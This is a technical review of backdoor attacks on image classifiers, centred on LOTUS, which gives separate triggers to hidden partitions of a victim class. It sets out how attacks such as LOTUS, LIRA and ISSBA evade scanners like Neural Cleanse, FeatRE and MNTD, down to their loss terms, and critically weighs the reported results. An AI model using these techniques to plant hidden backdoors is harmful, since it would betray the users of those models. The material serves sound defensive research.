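Li and colleagues argue that pruning, trigger inversion and STRIP all depend on triggers being the same in every image. ISSBA did evade these defences in their tests, but another of their experiments complicates this explanation. When they added noise computed for one image to a different image, the backdoor activated only 23.3% of the time on ImageNet but 98.1% of the time on faces. A typical noise pattern therefore works on nearly every face image, which makes it a universal trigger. Neural Cleanse may have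 missed it because the noise covers the whole picture, while the scanner favours small masks. Li and colleagues' definition of a sample-specific attack requires only that patterns differ between images, whereas Nguyen and Tran's cross-trigger mode also enforces that a pattern made for one image fails on others.

Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, let the training procedure find the trigger. Their trigger function is

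T(x) = x + g(x), with every entry of g(x) between −ε and ε

where ε is 0.005. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that is little more than one step out of 255. For a while, the program alternates between adjusting g to fool the current classifier and adjusting the classifier to give correct answers on clean images and the target class on altered ones. It then freezes g and trains only the classifier. Each side adapts to the other, so that noise far too weak to work on an ordinary classifier becomes a reliable trigger for this one.

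LIRA's attack success rate (ASR) rounded to 100% on all four datasets when every class shared one target. In a repeat of the traffic-sign test, people were wrong 50.4% of the time, about as often as random guessing would be. Neural Cleanse, which penalises a trigger for the area of its mask, did not flag the models. LIRA changes each pixel so little that it can use the entire image. Doan and colleagues attribute STRIP's failure to the noise being specific to each image, since the noise for a blend of two images need not be the blend of their noises. They do not report how well one image's noise works on another, so it is unclear how much of the evasion comes from varying the noise between images and how much from spreading it thinly across each one.

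### What "split" can mean

Researchers have split triggers in several ways, only some of which make a finished model harder to scan. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) distinguishes the form of a trigger, such as distributed or composite, from whether the backdoor depends on the victim's class.

**Pieces spread over participants.** In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send their weight changes to a server, which averages them. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) divides one trigger into four pieces and gives each to a different malicious participant. No participant trains on the whole trigger, but the attacker uses it against the shared model, where it worked better than any single piece. On MNIST, 50 rounds after the attack, DBA still had an ASR of 89%, compared with 21% for an attack that inserted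 the whole trigger at once. *DBA-DFL* (2025) extends the idea to networks of participants without a central server. Splitting the trigger helps to hide the attack from a server that checks incoming updates, but does little to hide it from a scanner, because the finished model responds to one fixed pattern on any input.

**Several ordinary objects.** Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, built triggers from objects the model already recognises. For example, a classifier might label a photograph "speed limit" only if it shows a stop sign and a yield sign together. They tested the attack on seven tasks, and neither of two scanners detected any of the backdoors. The attack breaks the assumption that a trigger is a small foreign pattern. Even if an inversion recovered a stop sign or a yield sign, the result would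 look like a natural feature, much like the antlers that misled ABS.

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced Adaptive-Patch, an attack designed to evade defenses like Spectral Signatures. The attacker has several patches but puts only some of them on each poisoned training image, often faintly. Some of these images keep their correct labels, as cover samples do. Because the poisoned images no longer share one strong signal, their representations lie closer to those of genuine images. To attack the finished model, the attacker combines patches at full strength, and the model responds to this combined trigger on images of any class.

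LOTUS gives different groups of images within the victim class different triggers. Each trigger is complete, unlike the pieces in the attacks above, which combine to form one trigger. Each should work only on its own group, and combining the triggers should make the attack fail.

Subpopulation poisoning is related to LOTUS but uses no trigger. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2021), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, select a group within the data, either by a known attribute or by clustering a model's representations, and add wrongly labelled examples of that group to the training set. The model might then misclassify stop signs photographed at dusk but classify other stop signs correctly. Trigger inversion has nothing to reconstruct. However, the errors occur on clean images, so a defender with enough test images of stop signs at dusk can notice them. The attacker also cannot make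 the model misclassify a daytime sign by adding something to it.

### Pixel and FeatRE: better searches for a trigger

Neural Cleanse sometimes misses a good trigger because of how it optimises. In the stamping formula, x' = (1 − m)·x + m·p, the effect of changing the pattern at a pixel is proportional to m, and the effect of changing the mask is proportional to p − x. If the mask is close to zero at a pixel, the search gets almost no information about which colour would work there, and if the colour is wrong, raising the mask does not help. The search can therefore settle on a poor trigger.

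Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022) removed the mask in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*. Their method, usually called Pixel, searches directly for the amount to add and the amount to subtract at each pixel:

x' = clip(x + b⁺ − b⁻)

Here clip keeps the result within the valid range of pixel values. The program passes both amounts through a tanh function, which flattens at its ends. Each amount therefore tends to settle near zero or its maximum, so the search usually changes a few pixels strongly instead of many pixels slightly. Tao and colleagues report that the resulting triggers change fewer pixels and succeed more often than those of earlier methods.

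Pixel improves on Neural Cleanse's search method, but it still looks for one pattern that flips a whole batch. A defender can restrict the batch to stop signs to find a trigger like TaCT's, but this requires a search for every pair of classes. Restricting the batch won't help against the input-aware attack, where two stop signs need different patterns.

FeatRE, by Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), tries to deal with warps, filters and changing patterns by looking for what the stamped images have in common inside the network. It cuts the classifier into two parts. The first part, g, turns an image into features (activations in a deep layer), and the second, h, turns those features into an answer. FeatRE then searches for a transformation T of the images together with a mask m over the features:

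min over T, m of Σₓ L(h((1 − m)·g(T(x)) + m·t), target)

where t is the average of g(T(x)) over the batch. T is a small network, so it can represent a warp or a filter as well as a patch. Without further limits, it could also redraw every image as a speed limit sign. The program therefore requires T(x) to stay close to x, the mask to cover few features, and the masked features to be nearly the same in every transformed image.

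The last requirement expresses FeatRE's main assumption. Deep layers of a trained classifier tend to make classes linearly separable, so a flat surface, or hyperplane, can divide one from another. Wang, Mei and colleagues observed that stamped images also gather around a hyperplane, on which certain features have fixed values whatever else the image shows. In the running example, a warped stop sign and a warped yield sign would differ in most features but share a few that represent the warping. FeatRE detected backdoored models with 93% average accuracy across four datasets and seven attacks.

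A trigger that varies in pixel space can still have a constant effect on features. ISSBA seems to be an example, since its noise differs between images but always encodes the same string. A constant effect is less safe to assume if the model has to combine the trigger with the content of the victim class, as in TaCT, or if the attacker uses several triggers that produce different features. Images stamped with those triggers need not lie on one hyperplane in feature space.

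### Learning to recognise a backdoored model

Two methods treat scanning as a classification problem instead of reconstructing the trigger. The defender trains many clean and many backdoored models, then trains a meta-classifier that uses a model's answers to predict whether that model is backdoored.

Universal Litmus Patterns (ULP) detects backdoored models with a few artificial images. It feeds each image to every model in a training collection of clean and backdoored models and records the output scores. It then adjusts the images' pixels together with the weights of a meta-classifier, which classifies models by their scores, until the scores of clean and backdoored models differ as much as possible. The defender can then check a new model quickly by running it on the finished images. Most of the computation goes into preparation, and the 2020 experiments involved thousands of networks.

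MNTD comes from *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2021), by Xu, Wang and colleagues. It also learns its test inputs along with the meta-classifier, and it needs only a model's outputs, not its weights. Since the defender does not know the attack, MNTD trains its example backdoored models with random target classes and triggers of random shape, position and transparency. Xu and colleagues report an average AUC of 97% across several kinds of data. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one.

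Neither method relies on one trigger flipping every class, but both rely on the new model resembling the training collection closely enough for the learned differences to carry over. A meta-classifier trained mostly on models with universal patches may miss a model that reacts only to stop signs with an image-specific pattern. The defender could add such models to the collection, but would have to think of the attack first and spend the compute to train them.

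### Repair, and why faint triggers get lost

A defender can also repair every suspect model without looking for a trigger. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which Li, Lyu and colleagues introduced in 2021 in a paper of that name, improves on plain fine-tuning in two steps. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the model on a small clean set, about 5% of the training data in the main experiments. This copy is the teacher. The defender then trains the original model, the student, on the same images with a second loss:

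L = L_class + β · Σ (distance between teacher's and student's attention maps)

The sum runs over several layers. An attention map adds up the activations of all of a layer's channels to show how strongly the layer responds at each position in the image. A backdoored model may respond strongly to a position or texture that the teacher now responds to less strongly, and the second loss trains the student to reduce its response too. The method depends on the first step having removed some of the backdoor from the teacher.

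Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) looks for neurons to remove. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021), Wu and Wang found that small, deliberately chosen changes to a backdoored model's neurons make it assign clean images to the target class. The same changes have less effect on a clean model. They use this weakness as follows:

1. The program gives each neuron a mask value between 0 and 1, starting at 1.
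2. It searches for small changes to the neurons that do the most damage to accuracy on clean images.
3. It adjusts the mask values to keep accuracy high both with and without those changes, and repeats the search.
4. It removes the neurons whose mask values have fallen below a threshold.

ANP requires backdoor neurons to be unusually sensitive, whereas Fine-Pruning requires them to be inactive on clean images. Wu and Wang report that 1% of the clean training data was enough for ANP.

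Backdoors with faint sample-specific triggers tend to be vulnerable to retraining, and a rough calculation suggests why. The calculation treats the part of a network that detects the trigger as a weighted sum of pixel values, with a weight vector of length 1. A 3×3 colour patch changes 27 values by up to 1 each, so it can shift the sum by at most √27, or about 5.2. LIRA changes all 3,072 values of a 32×32 colour image by at most 0.005, so it can shift the sum by at most 0.005 × √3072, or about 0.28. To respond as strongly to the noise as to the patch, the network must amplify it about nineteen times more, using weights tuned to a weak signal across the whole picture. Retraining on clean images changes those weights, and the clean loss does not reward preserving their response to the noise. Real networks are more complex than a single weighted sum, but the same imbalance is likely to matter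 in them.

Triggers computed for each image have a second difficulty. The classifier must recognise both the pattern and its match to the image, and the attacker trained the generator to suit one set of weights. If the defender changes those weights, the generator still produces patterns suited to the old ones.

The pruning results for these attacks do not contradict this. ISSBA's success rate fell by less than 5 points as Li and colleagues pruned neurons, and both of Nguyen and Tran's attacks also survived pruning. Pruning removes inactive neurons and leaves the remaining weights unchanged, while fine-tuning and NAD change weights throughout the network.

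## 2024: How LOTUS splits a class and gives each part its own trigger

Cheng and colleagues designed LOTUS to evade scanners that find universal triggers and to survive fine-tuning that tends to remove sample-specific ones. Its default triggers are solid-coloured patches at the side or in a corner of the image, about as easy for a network to learn as the stickers in *BadNets*. The attacker's secret is the rule that determines which patch works on which image.

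In the traffic-sign example, the attacker sorts photographs of stop signs into four groups and assigns yellow squares to group 1, red to group 2, blue to group 3 and green to group 4. The finished model should then behave as follows:

- It classifies a group 1 stop sign with a yellow square as "speed limit".
- It classifies the same sign with a blue square as "stop".
- It also answers "stop" if the sign has both a yellow and a blue square.
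- It classifies a yield sign with a yellow square as "yield".

Trigger Tᵢ should cause an error only on a victim-class image from partition i, and only when no other trigger is present. A defender who collects clean stop signs will probably get some from every partition. Adding the yellow square to all of them then causes errors on only about a quarter, and adding the other three squares as well removes those errors. No combination of the attacker's patches causes errors on the whole batch.

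The attacker has to work out an image's group before stamping it. This is easy for a digital image, because the attacker can run the grouping program on it. It would be harder for a real stop sign, since a photograph's group may depend on the light and the angle, so a sticker on a real sign would probably work less reliably than the Post-it that Gu and colleagues used.

### Dividing the victim class

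In explicit partitioning, the attacker groups images by known attributes. Using k attributes with t possible values each gives tᵏ groups. For example, two yes-or-no attributes, such as glasses and blond hair, split images of faces into four groups. Cheng and colleagues tested this on Restricted ImageNet, a dataset of 20 broad classes that each merge about four ImageNet classes. Its "birds" class contains bramblings, goldfinches, house finches and juncos, and LOTUS can use these four species as its partitions.

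Many datasets don't come with such subtypes, and a defender might guess the ones that exist. Implicit partitioning instead groups images by features that a network has learned, which people usually can't interpret. Cheng and colleagues show two groups of cats made this way, with no obvious difference between them. The procedure has four steps:

1. A pre-trained network, the encoder, turns each victim-class image into a list of features.
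2. K-means, a standard clustering method, sorts these lists into groups. It chooses the groups so that the squared distances between the lists and their group's average, or centre, add up to as little as possible.
3. The attacker gives each group its own label and trains a second classifier, the surrogate, on the whole dataset. For CIFAR-10 with four partitions, the surrogate has 13 classes: the nine other classes and the four groups.
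4. To place a new image, the attacker runs the surrogate and picks whichever of the four groups gets the highest score.

If a cluster is very large, the attacker drops some of its images to keep the groups roughly equal in size, although Cheng and colleagues say this is rarely necessary.

Both kinds of partitioning have close parallels in subpopulation poisoning, which attacks one group of clean images. Jagielski and colleagues grouped CIFAR-10 images by running K-means on a network's features, and found that the groups were easier to attack when the features came from deeper layers. In the five worst-affected groups, the error rate rose by an average of 18.7 percentage points when the clustering used raw pixels and 32.7 points when it used the deepest of four layers. It is apparently easier to make a model treat a group differently if the group matches distinctions that a network already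 makes.

Jagielski and colleagues assigned each new image to the group with the nearest centre. Cheng and colleagues tried this, but it worked poorly for LOTUS. K-means finds groups in the images it is given and isn't designed to classify new ones. It also uses only images from the victim class, whereas the surrogate learns the boundaries between groups and between classes together. The surrogate has the same architecture as the model under attack, so if the surrogate can learn a grouping, the attacked model probably can too.

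Cheng and colleagues measured the surrogate's effect by running the attack with and without it on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet18 network. With K-means alone, the ASR was 84.40%, and ASR-other, the average success rate with wrong triggers or combinations, was 19.01%. Adding the surrogate raised the ASR to 94.30% and cut ASR-other to 4.39%. With a Gaussian mixture model, a clustering method that takes each group's spread into account as well as its centre, the surrogate raised the ASR from 86.38% to 90.70% and cut ASR-other from 20.51% to 4.80%. With both clustering methods, the surrogate lowered ASR-other by more percentage points than it raised the ASR.

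### The four loss terms

The attacker trains the model to minimise a sum of four losses. As before, F_Θ is the model and L is the classification loss. Let v be the victim class, t the target class, and Tᵢ(x) the image x with trigger i stamped on it.

- **Benign utility loss:** L(F_Θ(x), z), averaged over all clean images x with their correct labels z. It keeps the model accurate on ordinary inputs.
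- **Attack target loss:** L(F_Θ(Tᵢ(x)), t), for victim-class images x in partition i. It trains the model to classify a group 1 stop sign with a yellow square as "speed limit".
- **Label-specific loss:** L(F_Θ(Tᵢ(x)), z), for images x from other classes that the partitioning method also places in partition i. It trains the model to keep classifying a yield sign with a yellow square as "yield".
- **Dynamic loss:** Σ_S L(F_Θ(S(x)), v), for victim-class images x in partition i. S runs over every non-empty set of triggers except the set that contains only Tᵢ. It trains the model to answer "stop" whenever a stop sign carries a wrong square or more than one square.

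The program adds up the last three terms over all partitions.

The label-specific loss serves the same purpose as the cover samples in TaCT, and the dynamic loss resembles the cross-trigger mode of the input-aware attack. LOTUS must also account for combinations of triggers, because it uses several fixed triggers and a defender's search could find a pattern that includes all of them.

### Plain poisoning produces universal triggers

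The first two losses alone don't teach the model to tie each trigger to its own partition. With only those losses, the training data would contain group 1 signs with yellow squares, group 2 signs with red squares and so on, all labelled "speed limit". Cheng and colleagues trained a ResNet18 model on CIFAR-10 this way, with four partitions. They then stamped each of the 15 possible sets of triggers on the test images from each partition. Every set worked on every partition, with all 60 success rates at least 92% and an average of 97.94%.

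A model can fit every training image by checking whether the square matches the sign's group, but it can also do so by outputting "speed limit" for any sign with a coloured square. The second rule is simpler, and models tend to learn it.

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) describe a similar shortcut in ordinary backdoors, where poisoned training teaches a model to map the trigger to the target class regardless of what the image shows. They measured the average shift a trigger causes in a network's features and multiplied it by the last layer's weights. The target class's score rose sharply, while the other scores hardly changed. If four coloured squares all produce roughly the same shift, any of them will work on any sign.

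### Correcting single triggers leaves combinations working

Cheng and colleagues' remedy, which they call adversarial poisoning, is to add counterexamples. The attacker also stamps each victim-class image with the triggers of other partitions, one at a time, and keeps the label "stop". This lowered the average success rate of single wrong triggers from 97.86% to 18.95%, but combinations of triggers still succeeded 73.88% of the time. Triggers 2, 3 and 4 stamped together succeeded on every image tested from partition 2.

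A calculation with invented numbers suggests why. Suppose the model adds up evidence for "speed limit" and outputs that label if the total exceeds 3. On a group 1 sign, the matching yellow square contributes 5. The model must output "stop" when the sign has only a blue square, but it already does this for signs without any square, so the blue square can contribute 0. A sign with both squares then gets a total of 5, and the model outputs "speed limit".

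Cheng and colleagues give much the same explanation in terms of features. An image from partition i already looks like a member of the victim class, so the model learns little from training on one that has a wrong trigger and the victim-class label. It tends to treat the wrong trigger as noise, and the right trigger still dominates when both are present.

If someone stamps all four squares on every stop sign, each sign carries its matching square along with three that have little effect on the model's output. The four squares together therefore act as one trigger for the whole class. A trigger-inversion search can find such a pattern without knowing the partitions, which would undo the attacker's work.

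### Training on pairs

To rule out every combination directly, the attacker would have to train on all the sets in the dynamic loss. With n triggers, that means 2ⁿ − 2 cases per partition, excluding the empty set and the set with only the matching trigger. Training on all of them would be slow, and the added images would outnumber the rest of the class.

Trigger focusing replaces the dynamic loss with a shorter one. For a victim-class image x in partition i, it is

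Σ_{j≠i} [L(F_Θ(Tⱼ(x)), v) + L(F_Θ(TᵢTⱼ(x)), v)]

where TᵢTⱼ(x) is the image with both triggers. The first part is the same as in adversarial poisoning. The second pairs the matching trigger with each wrong one and keeps the victim-class label. Each part has n − 1 cases, so there are 2n − 2 per partition. For four partitions this means 6 cases instead of 14, and for sixteen partitions 30 instead of 65,534. The code that Cheng and colleagues released has lower defaults than the formula implies, with three single-trigger examples and one combined example for four partitions.

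In the invented example, training on pairs prevents the model from ignoring the blue square. A group 1 sign with yellow alone must still total more than 3 to activate the backdoor, but with yellow and blue it must total 3 or less. If yellow contributes 5, blue has to contribute −2 or less. Suppose blue and red each contribute −4. Yellow and blue then total 1, and adding red brings the total down to −3. The model has never trained on all three squares together, but it outputs "stop" because each wrong square lowers the total. Real networks do not simply add contributions like this, but the example shows how training on pairs could also stop larger combinations from activating the backdoor.

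Cheng and colleagues compared the three strategies on ResNet18 and CIFAR-10 with four partitions. The last column gives Neural Cleanse's anomaly index, where a value above 2 counts as a detection.

| Strategy | Benign accuracy | ASR | Wrong single triggers | Combinations | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain poisoning | 94.79% | 98.80% | 97.86% | 97.88% | 5.338 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 94.47% | 94.20% | 18.95% | 73.88% | 2.161 |
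| Trigger focusing | 94.71% | 91.40% | 14.15% | 0.02% | 1.156 |

Training on pairs almost eliminated successful combinations, but it did only slightly better than adversarial poisoning against wrong single triggers. It also lowered the ASR with the right trigger by a few points, probably because the model trains on many more stamped images that it must classify correctly. The attacker can recover some of this drop by slightly reducing the weight of the dynamic loss. When Cheng and colleagues did this on another network, VGG11, the ASR rose from 93.80% to 98.20%, but the backdoor became somewhat easier to remove.

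The index for adversarial poisoning is weaker evidence than the other two. Cheng and colleagues consider that model easy for Neural Cleanse to detect, but its index of 2.161 is barely above the threshold, and the scanner's result can depend on where its search starts.

### What the 3.04% average leaves out

For the model with trigger focusing, Cheng and colleagues also report that wrong triggers and combinations succeeded 3.04% of the time on average. This makes the triggers look better confined than they are. Each partition has three wrong single triggers and 11 combinations, so the four partitions have 12 single-trigger cases and 44 combinations. Their average is

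(12 × 14.15% + 44 × 0.02%) / 56 ≈ 3.05%

which matches the reported figure apart from rounding. Combinations make up 44 of the 56 cases and almost never work, so they pull the average down. A wrong single trigger still succeeds about one time in seven.

The single-trigger rate is also the better test of whether the model has learned the partitions, because the model has to identify an image's group to reject a wrong single trigger. It could reject a combination of triggers just by detecting more than one square.

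A defender searching for a trigger would test it on images both inside and outside the partition it was made for. If the partitions are equal in size, a single trigger stamped on the whole victim class succeeds on about 91.4% of one quarter of the images and 14.15% of the other three quarters, or about 33% overall. If the trigger worked only on its own partition, the figure would be 23%. Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger that flips more than 99% of its batch. Even 33% is far below that, so the search has to look for some other pattern.

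The ASR-other figures for LOTUS models on other datasets, which range from 1.79% to 6.87%, are averaged in the same way. If combinations almost always fail in those models too, and every wrong case counts equally, wrong single triggers would succeed at about 4.7 times the average rate, or between 8% and 32% of the time. The reported standard deviations are all more than twice the averages, so the failures are clearly uneven.

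### The maximum trigger subset argument

Cheng and colleagues offer a more formal reason why training on pairs should be enough. Suppose an image from partition 1 carries a set of triggers. During training, the attacker may have stamped several subsets of that set, including the full set, on partition 1 images. One of these subsets is a maximum subset if no larger one contains it. They hypothesize that if all the maximum subsets had the same label in training, the model will give the image that label. The hypothesis doesn't cover cases where their labels differ.

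With adversarial poisoning, the maximum subsets of {T₁, T₂} are {T₁}, which had the target label, and {T₂}, which had the victim label. Because these labels conflict, the outcome is undecided, although Cheng and colleagues expect the model to predict the target class in practice.

With trigger focusing, the labels of the maximum subsets always agree. If the image carries T₂ and T₃ but not its own trigger, T₁, the maximum subsets are {T₂} and {T₃}, and both had the victim label. If it carries T₁, T₂ and T₃, the maximum subsets are {T₁, T₂} and {T₁, T₃}, which also had the victim label. The same reasoning applies to any number of triggers, so only T₁ alone should produce the target class.

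This proof depends entirely on the hypothesis, which Cheng and colleagues present as unproved and hard to quantify. Their experiment does support its prediction for combinations. Trigger focusing trains the model on only three of the 11 combinations for each partition and leaves out the other eight: three pairs of wrong triggers, four sets of three, and the full set of four. The average success rate over all 44 combinations was 0.02%, so none of them can have succeeded more than about 1% of the time.

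The hypothesis does worse for single triggers. Under plain poisoning, the attacker never stamps T₂ on partition 1 images, so the only maximum subset of {T₂} is the empty set, meaning a clean image with the victim label. Cheng and colleagues count the empty set this way when they discuss adversarial poisoning. Under the hypothesis, T₂ should then fail on partition 1, but wrong single triggers succeeded 97.86% of the time. They should also always fail after trigger focusing, but 14.15% still succeeded, even though the attacker had trained against exactly those cases. The hypothesis is therefore better understood as a rough guide to combinations than as a theory of what the model learns.

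There also seems to be no better theory. *Lilith* (2026) reports that the conditions under which a backdoor extends to triggers beyond those in its training data are not sufficiently understood.

### Results across datasets and networks

Cheng and colleagues tested LOTUS on four datasets and seven network architectures, in 12 combinations of dataset, network and partitioning method. Besides CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, they used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces that they divided into eight classes by facial attributes. For each model, they split the victim class, which was the dataset's first, into four partitions and used the last class as the target.

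The attack success rate ranged from 89.00% on CIFAR-100 to 96.50% on Restricted ImageNet. The model that reached 96.50% used known subtypes as partitions. These subtypes are probably easier to learn because they were separate classes in the original ImageNet, although another network with the same kind of partitions reached only 92.50%. Benign accuracy was at most 1.07 percentage points below that of a clean model.

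Small differences between these results probably mean little. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with K-means and four partitions, Cheng and colleagues report ASRs of 94.30%, 93.80% and 91.40% in different experiments. CIFAR-100 has only about 100 test images per class, so one image changes the ASR by about one percentage point.

This variation is about as large as the effect of most design choices tested on CIFAR-10. Changing the encoder gave ASRs between 91.60% and 94.30%. Patches of 3×3, 6×6 and 10×10 pixels all gave about 94%. Logos worked as well as coloured patches, while Instagram-style filters did slightly worse, with an ASR of 89.10% and an ASR-other of 6.90%. Filters cover the whole image, so two of them always overlap, which may make their combinations harder to learn. The choice of classes mattered somewhat more, with ASRs ranging from 89.60% (cats classified as birds) to 95.70% (cars classified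 as frogs). The attack still worked with as many as 16 partitions.

Yu, Yin and colleagues later trained 44 LOTUS models on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with the default settings for *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026). They report that all the backdoored models in their tests had high accuracy and a high ASR.

LOTUS's triggers sometimes work on images from outside the victim class. Cheng and colleagues stamped images from other classes with the trigger for the partition each image fell into. The model gave the target label to 11.23% of them on CIFAR-100, 12.22% on Restricted ImageNet, 14.37% on CIFAR-10 and 19.67% on CelebA. The CelebA classes may be harder to tell apart, since even a clean model classified only about 80% of those images correctly. TaCT, which has one trigger and no partitions, reduced the corresponding rate to 4.8% in a test on traffic signs,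 not on any of these datasets.

The attack also needs enough images for each partition. On CIFAR-10, Cheng and colleagues reduced the number from their default of 1,000:

| Images per partition | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 93.90% | 90.70% | 91.20% | 81.10% | 79.40% |
| ASR-other | 5.65% | 7.09% | 5.77% | 9.46% | 8.64% |
| Benign accuracy | 94.74% | 93.94% | 94.45% | 92.00% | 89.46% |

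With 50 images per partition, the model also lost more than five points of accuracy on clean images, which a user might notice. Cheng and colleagues conclude that LOTUS generally needs about 1,000 images in the victim class, or 250 for each of four partitions. But the attack still succeeded at least 89% of the time on CIFAR-100, which has only about 500 training images per class, or 125 per partition, so 1,000 can't be a strict minimum.

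Cheng and colleagues also built a version that attacks images of every class. They divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, gave each pair its own trigger and used one target class for all five. The ASR was 95.99%, ASR-other was 5.94%, and Neural Cleanse did not flag the model. But these partitions follow the class labels, which the defender knows. A defender who searches one victim class at a time would automatically use images from a single partition, so this version loses much of the protection that the original attack gets from keeping its partitions secret.

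## 2024: How LOTUS fared against scanners and backdoor removal

Cheng and colleagues claim in their abstract that LOTUS effectively evades 13 detection and mitigation techniques, but they name 14: four trigger-inversion scanners, two meta-classifiers, two methods that look for stamped images and six repair methods. The count would be 13 if plain fine-tuning were excluded. The word "evades" is a bigger problem because it overstates the results. LOTUS escaped all four inversion scanners, but the evidence that it evaded the meta-classifiers and the stamped-image methods is thin, and every repair method cut the attack's success by at least half.

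### The test against four inversion scanners

For the main detection test, Cheng and colleagues planted eight kinds of backdoor in ResNet18 models for CIFAR-10. Besides LOTUS, they used BadNets, the input-aware attack, WaNet, ISSBA, LIRA, and two attacks that make their triggers with a generative network, Dynamic and DFST. Every attack had airplanes as the victim class and trucks as the target class.

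Neural Cleanse, Pixel, ABS and FeatRE each received 100 clean images of airplanes and searched for triggers that would make the model classify them as one of the other classes. This made detection easier, because a defender would normally have to try every class as the possible victim, which on CIFAR-10 means 90 searches instead of nine. Each scanner used its official threshold.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse, Pixel and ABS | FeatRE |
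|---|---|---|
| BadNets, Dynamic, ISSBA, LIRA, DFST | caught | not run |
| Input-aware, WaNet | missed | caught |
| LOTUS | missed | missed |

LOTUS was the only attack that no scanner detected, so on this test Cheng and colleagues are right to call it the most evasive of the eight. However, they report only one score per attack and scanner, which is too few to calculate a true positive rate, and Neural Cleanse's result can vary with the random starting point of its search. Still, Neural Cleanse also missed LOTUS in two of their other experiments, one comparing training strategies and one testing a version that attacks every class, where the anomaly index was 1.614.

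Whether a scanner detects an attack can also depend on the test set-up. ISSBA and LIRA both evaded Neural Cleanse in their original papers' tests, which used universal backdoors and searched over all classes at once. Neural Cleanse detected both attacks in the LOTUS tests, where there was one victim class and the scanner was given that class.

### Why none of the four triggers stood out

Cheng and colleagues measured how often each trigger worked on each partition of a LOTUS model. The last column below applies their success rates to a batch of 100 victim-class images, 25 from each partition.

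| Trigger | Partition 1 | Partition 2 | Partition 3 | Partition 4 | Images flipped out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.4% | 15.4% | 12.7% | 23.9% | 36 |
| 2 | 14.3% | 93.1% | 22.7% | 9.0% | 35 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 6.6% | 90.4% | 1.7% | 26 |
| 4 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 10.5% | 90.0% | 37 |

On average, a true trigger flips about 33 of the 100 images, which matches the earlier estimate. A defender who doesn't know the partitions would see this class-wide attack success rate (ASR) of about 33%, while the attacker, who knows them, sees 91.4%.

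ABS and FeatRE score a model by the success rate of the best trigger they can construct. Even if one of them reconstructed the attacker's patch perfectly, the score would be between 26% and 37%, but the released code for ABS flags a model only if its score exceeds 88%. For the average trigger to reach 88%, about 96 of the 100 images would have to come from that trigger's partition.

The arithmetic affects Neural Cleanse and Pixel less directly, because they judge a trigger by its size. Neural Cleanse keeps adjusting its pattern until nearly the whole batch flips. If it finds the yellow square for group 1, it still has to flip about two thirds of the images. Adding the red square for group 2 makes things worse, because a LOTUS model almost never responds to two squares together. The search probably has to settle for a pattern that makes an airplane look like a truck to any classifier. That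 pattern need not be much smaller than the ones it finds for birds or ships, so the target class doesn't stand out.

A comparison with adversarial poisoning, which trains against wrong single triggers but not against pairs, supports this account. In the model trained this way, each single trigger also flips only about 30 to 42 images out of 100. But triggers 3 and 4 stamped together flip 97, so one pattern works on nearly the whole class, and Neural Cleanse narrowly flagged the model. Trigger focusing hardly changes the flip rates of single triggers, but it removes such combinations, which was enough to bring Neural Cleanse's index below the threshold.

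A low attack success rate (ASR) can apparently hide a backdoor from Neural Cleanse even without partitions. In *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), the scanner clearly identified the target class of a model with a high ASR but could not tell a model with a low ASR from a clean one. However, lowering the ASR this way makes the attacker's own attempts fail more often, while LOTUS lowers it only for people who don't know the partitions.

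Cheng and colleagues also argue that LOTUS breaks FeatRE's assumption that stamped images gather around one hyperplane. This is plausible, since the model has to compare four different patches with the content of the image. But they don't separate this from a simpler explanation, which is that FeatRE looks for one transformation that works on the whole batch, and a low class-wide ASR would make that search fail however the features were arranged.

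The reconstructed triggers are not much use as clues to LOTUS either. In the examples Cheng and colleagues show, the patterns Pixel found for BadNets, Dynamic, ISSBA and LIRA look similar to the real triggers, but the one it found for LOTUS looks nothing like the attacker's patches.

### Six models for two meta-classifiers

ULP and MNTD do not reconstruct a trigger, so a low class-wide ASR does not directly hinder them. Cheng and colleagues trained both on 250 CIFAR-10 models, half clean and half backdoored, from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition. Both classified more than 90% of these training models correctly. The researchers then applied them to six LOTUS models, with two to seven partitions.

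ULP flagged one of the six models, the one with three partitions. MNTD flagged three, those with two, four and five partitions. Cheng and colleagues report these results as accuracies of 16.7% and 50.0% and conclude that neither method can detect LOTUS.

That conclusion is too strong for MNTD. All six models had backdoors, so its 50% accuracy is a true positive rate. It would amount to guessing only if MNTD also flagged half of all clean models, and the table contains no clean models. A scanner that caught half of all LOTUS models with few false alarms would be useful. Six models are also too few for a precise estimate. Three out of six is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate from about 12% to 88%. A larger test was feasible, since Yu and colleagues later tried their own detector on more than 6,000 backdoored models, some made with LOTUS.

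The comparison also lacks a control: results for new models with ordinary backdoors. Without them, it is hard to tell whether LOTUS is unusually difficult for these methods or whether they were trained on too few models. High accuracy on the models used to train a classifier does not guarantee high accuracy on new ones, and the original ULP experiments involved thousands of networks rather than 250.

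### Looking for the stamped images

Cheng and colleagues also tried STRIP and Spectral Signatures, which examine images rather than models. They used a ResNet18 model for CIFAR-10 with learned partitions and a VGG16 model for Restricted ImageNet with bird species as partitions. For each model, they scored 400 clean and 400 stamped images and plotted the two score distributions. The distributions overlapped heavily in all four plots.

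STRIP failed because a LOTUS trigger works only if the image belongs to the right class and the right partition. STRIP blends the image with others, which can change both, and the model's predictions then vary about as much as they do for a clean image. STRIP had already shown the same weakness against TaCT and the input-aware attack.

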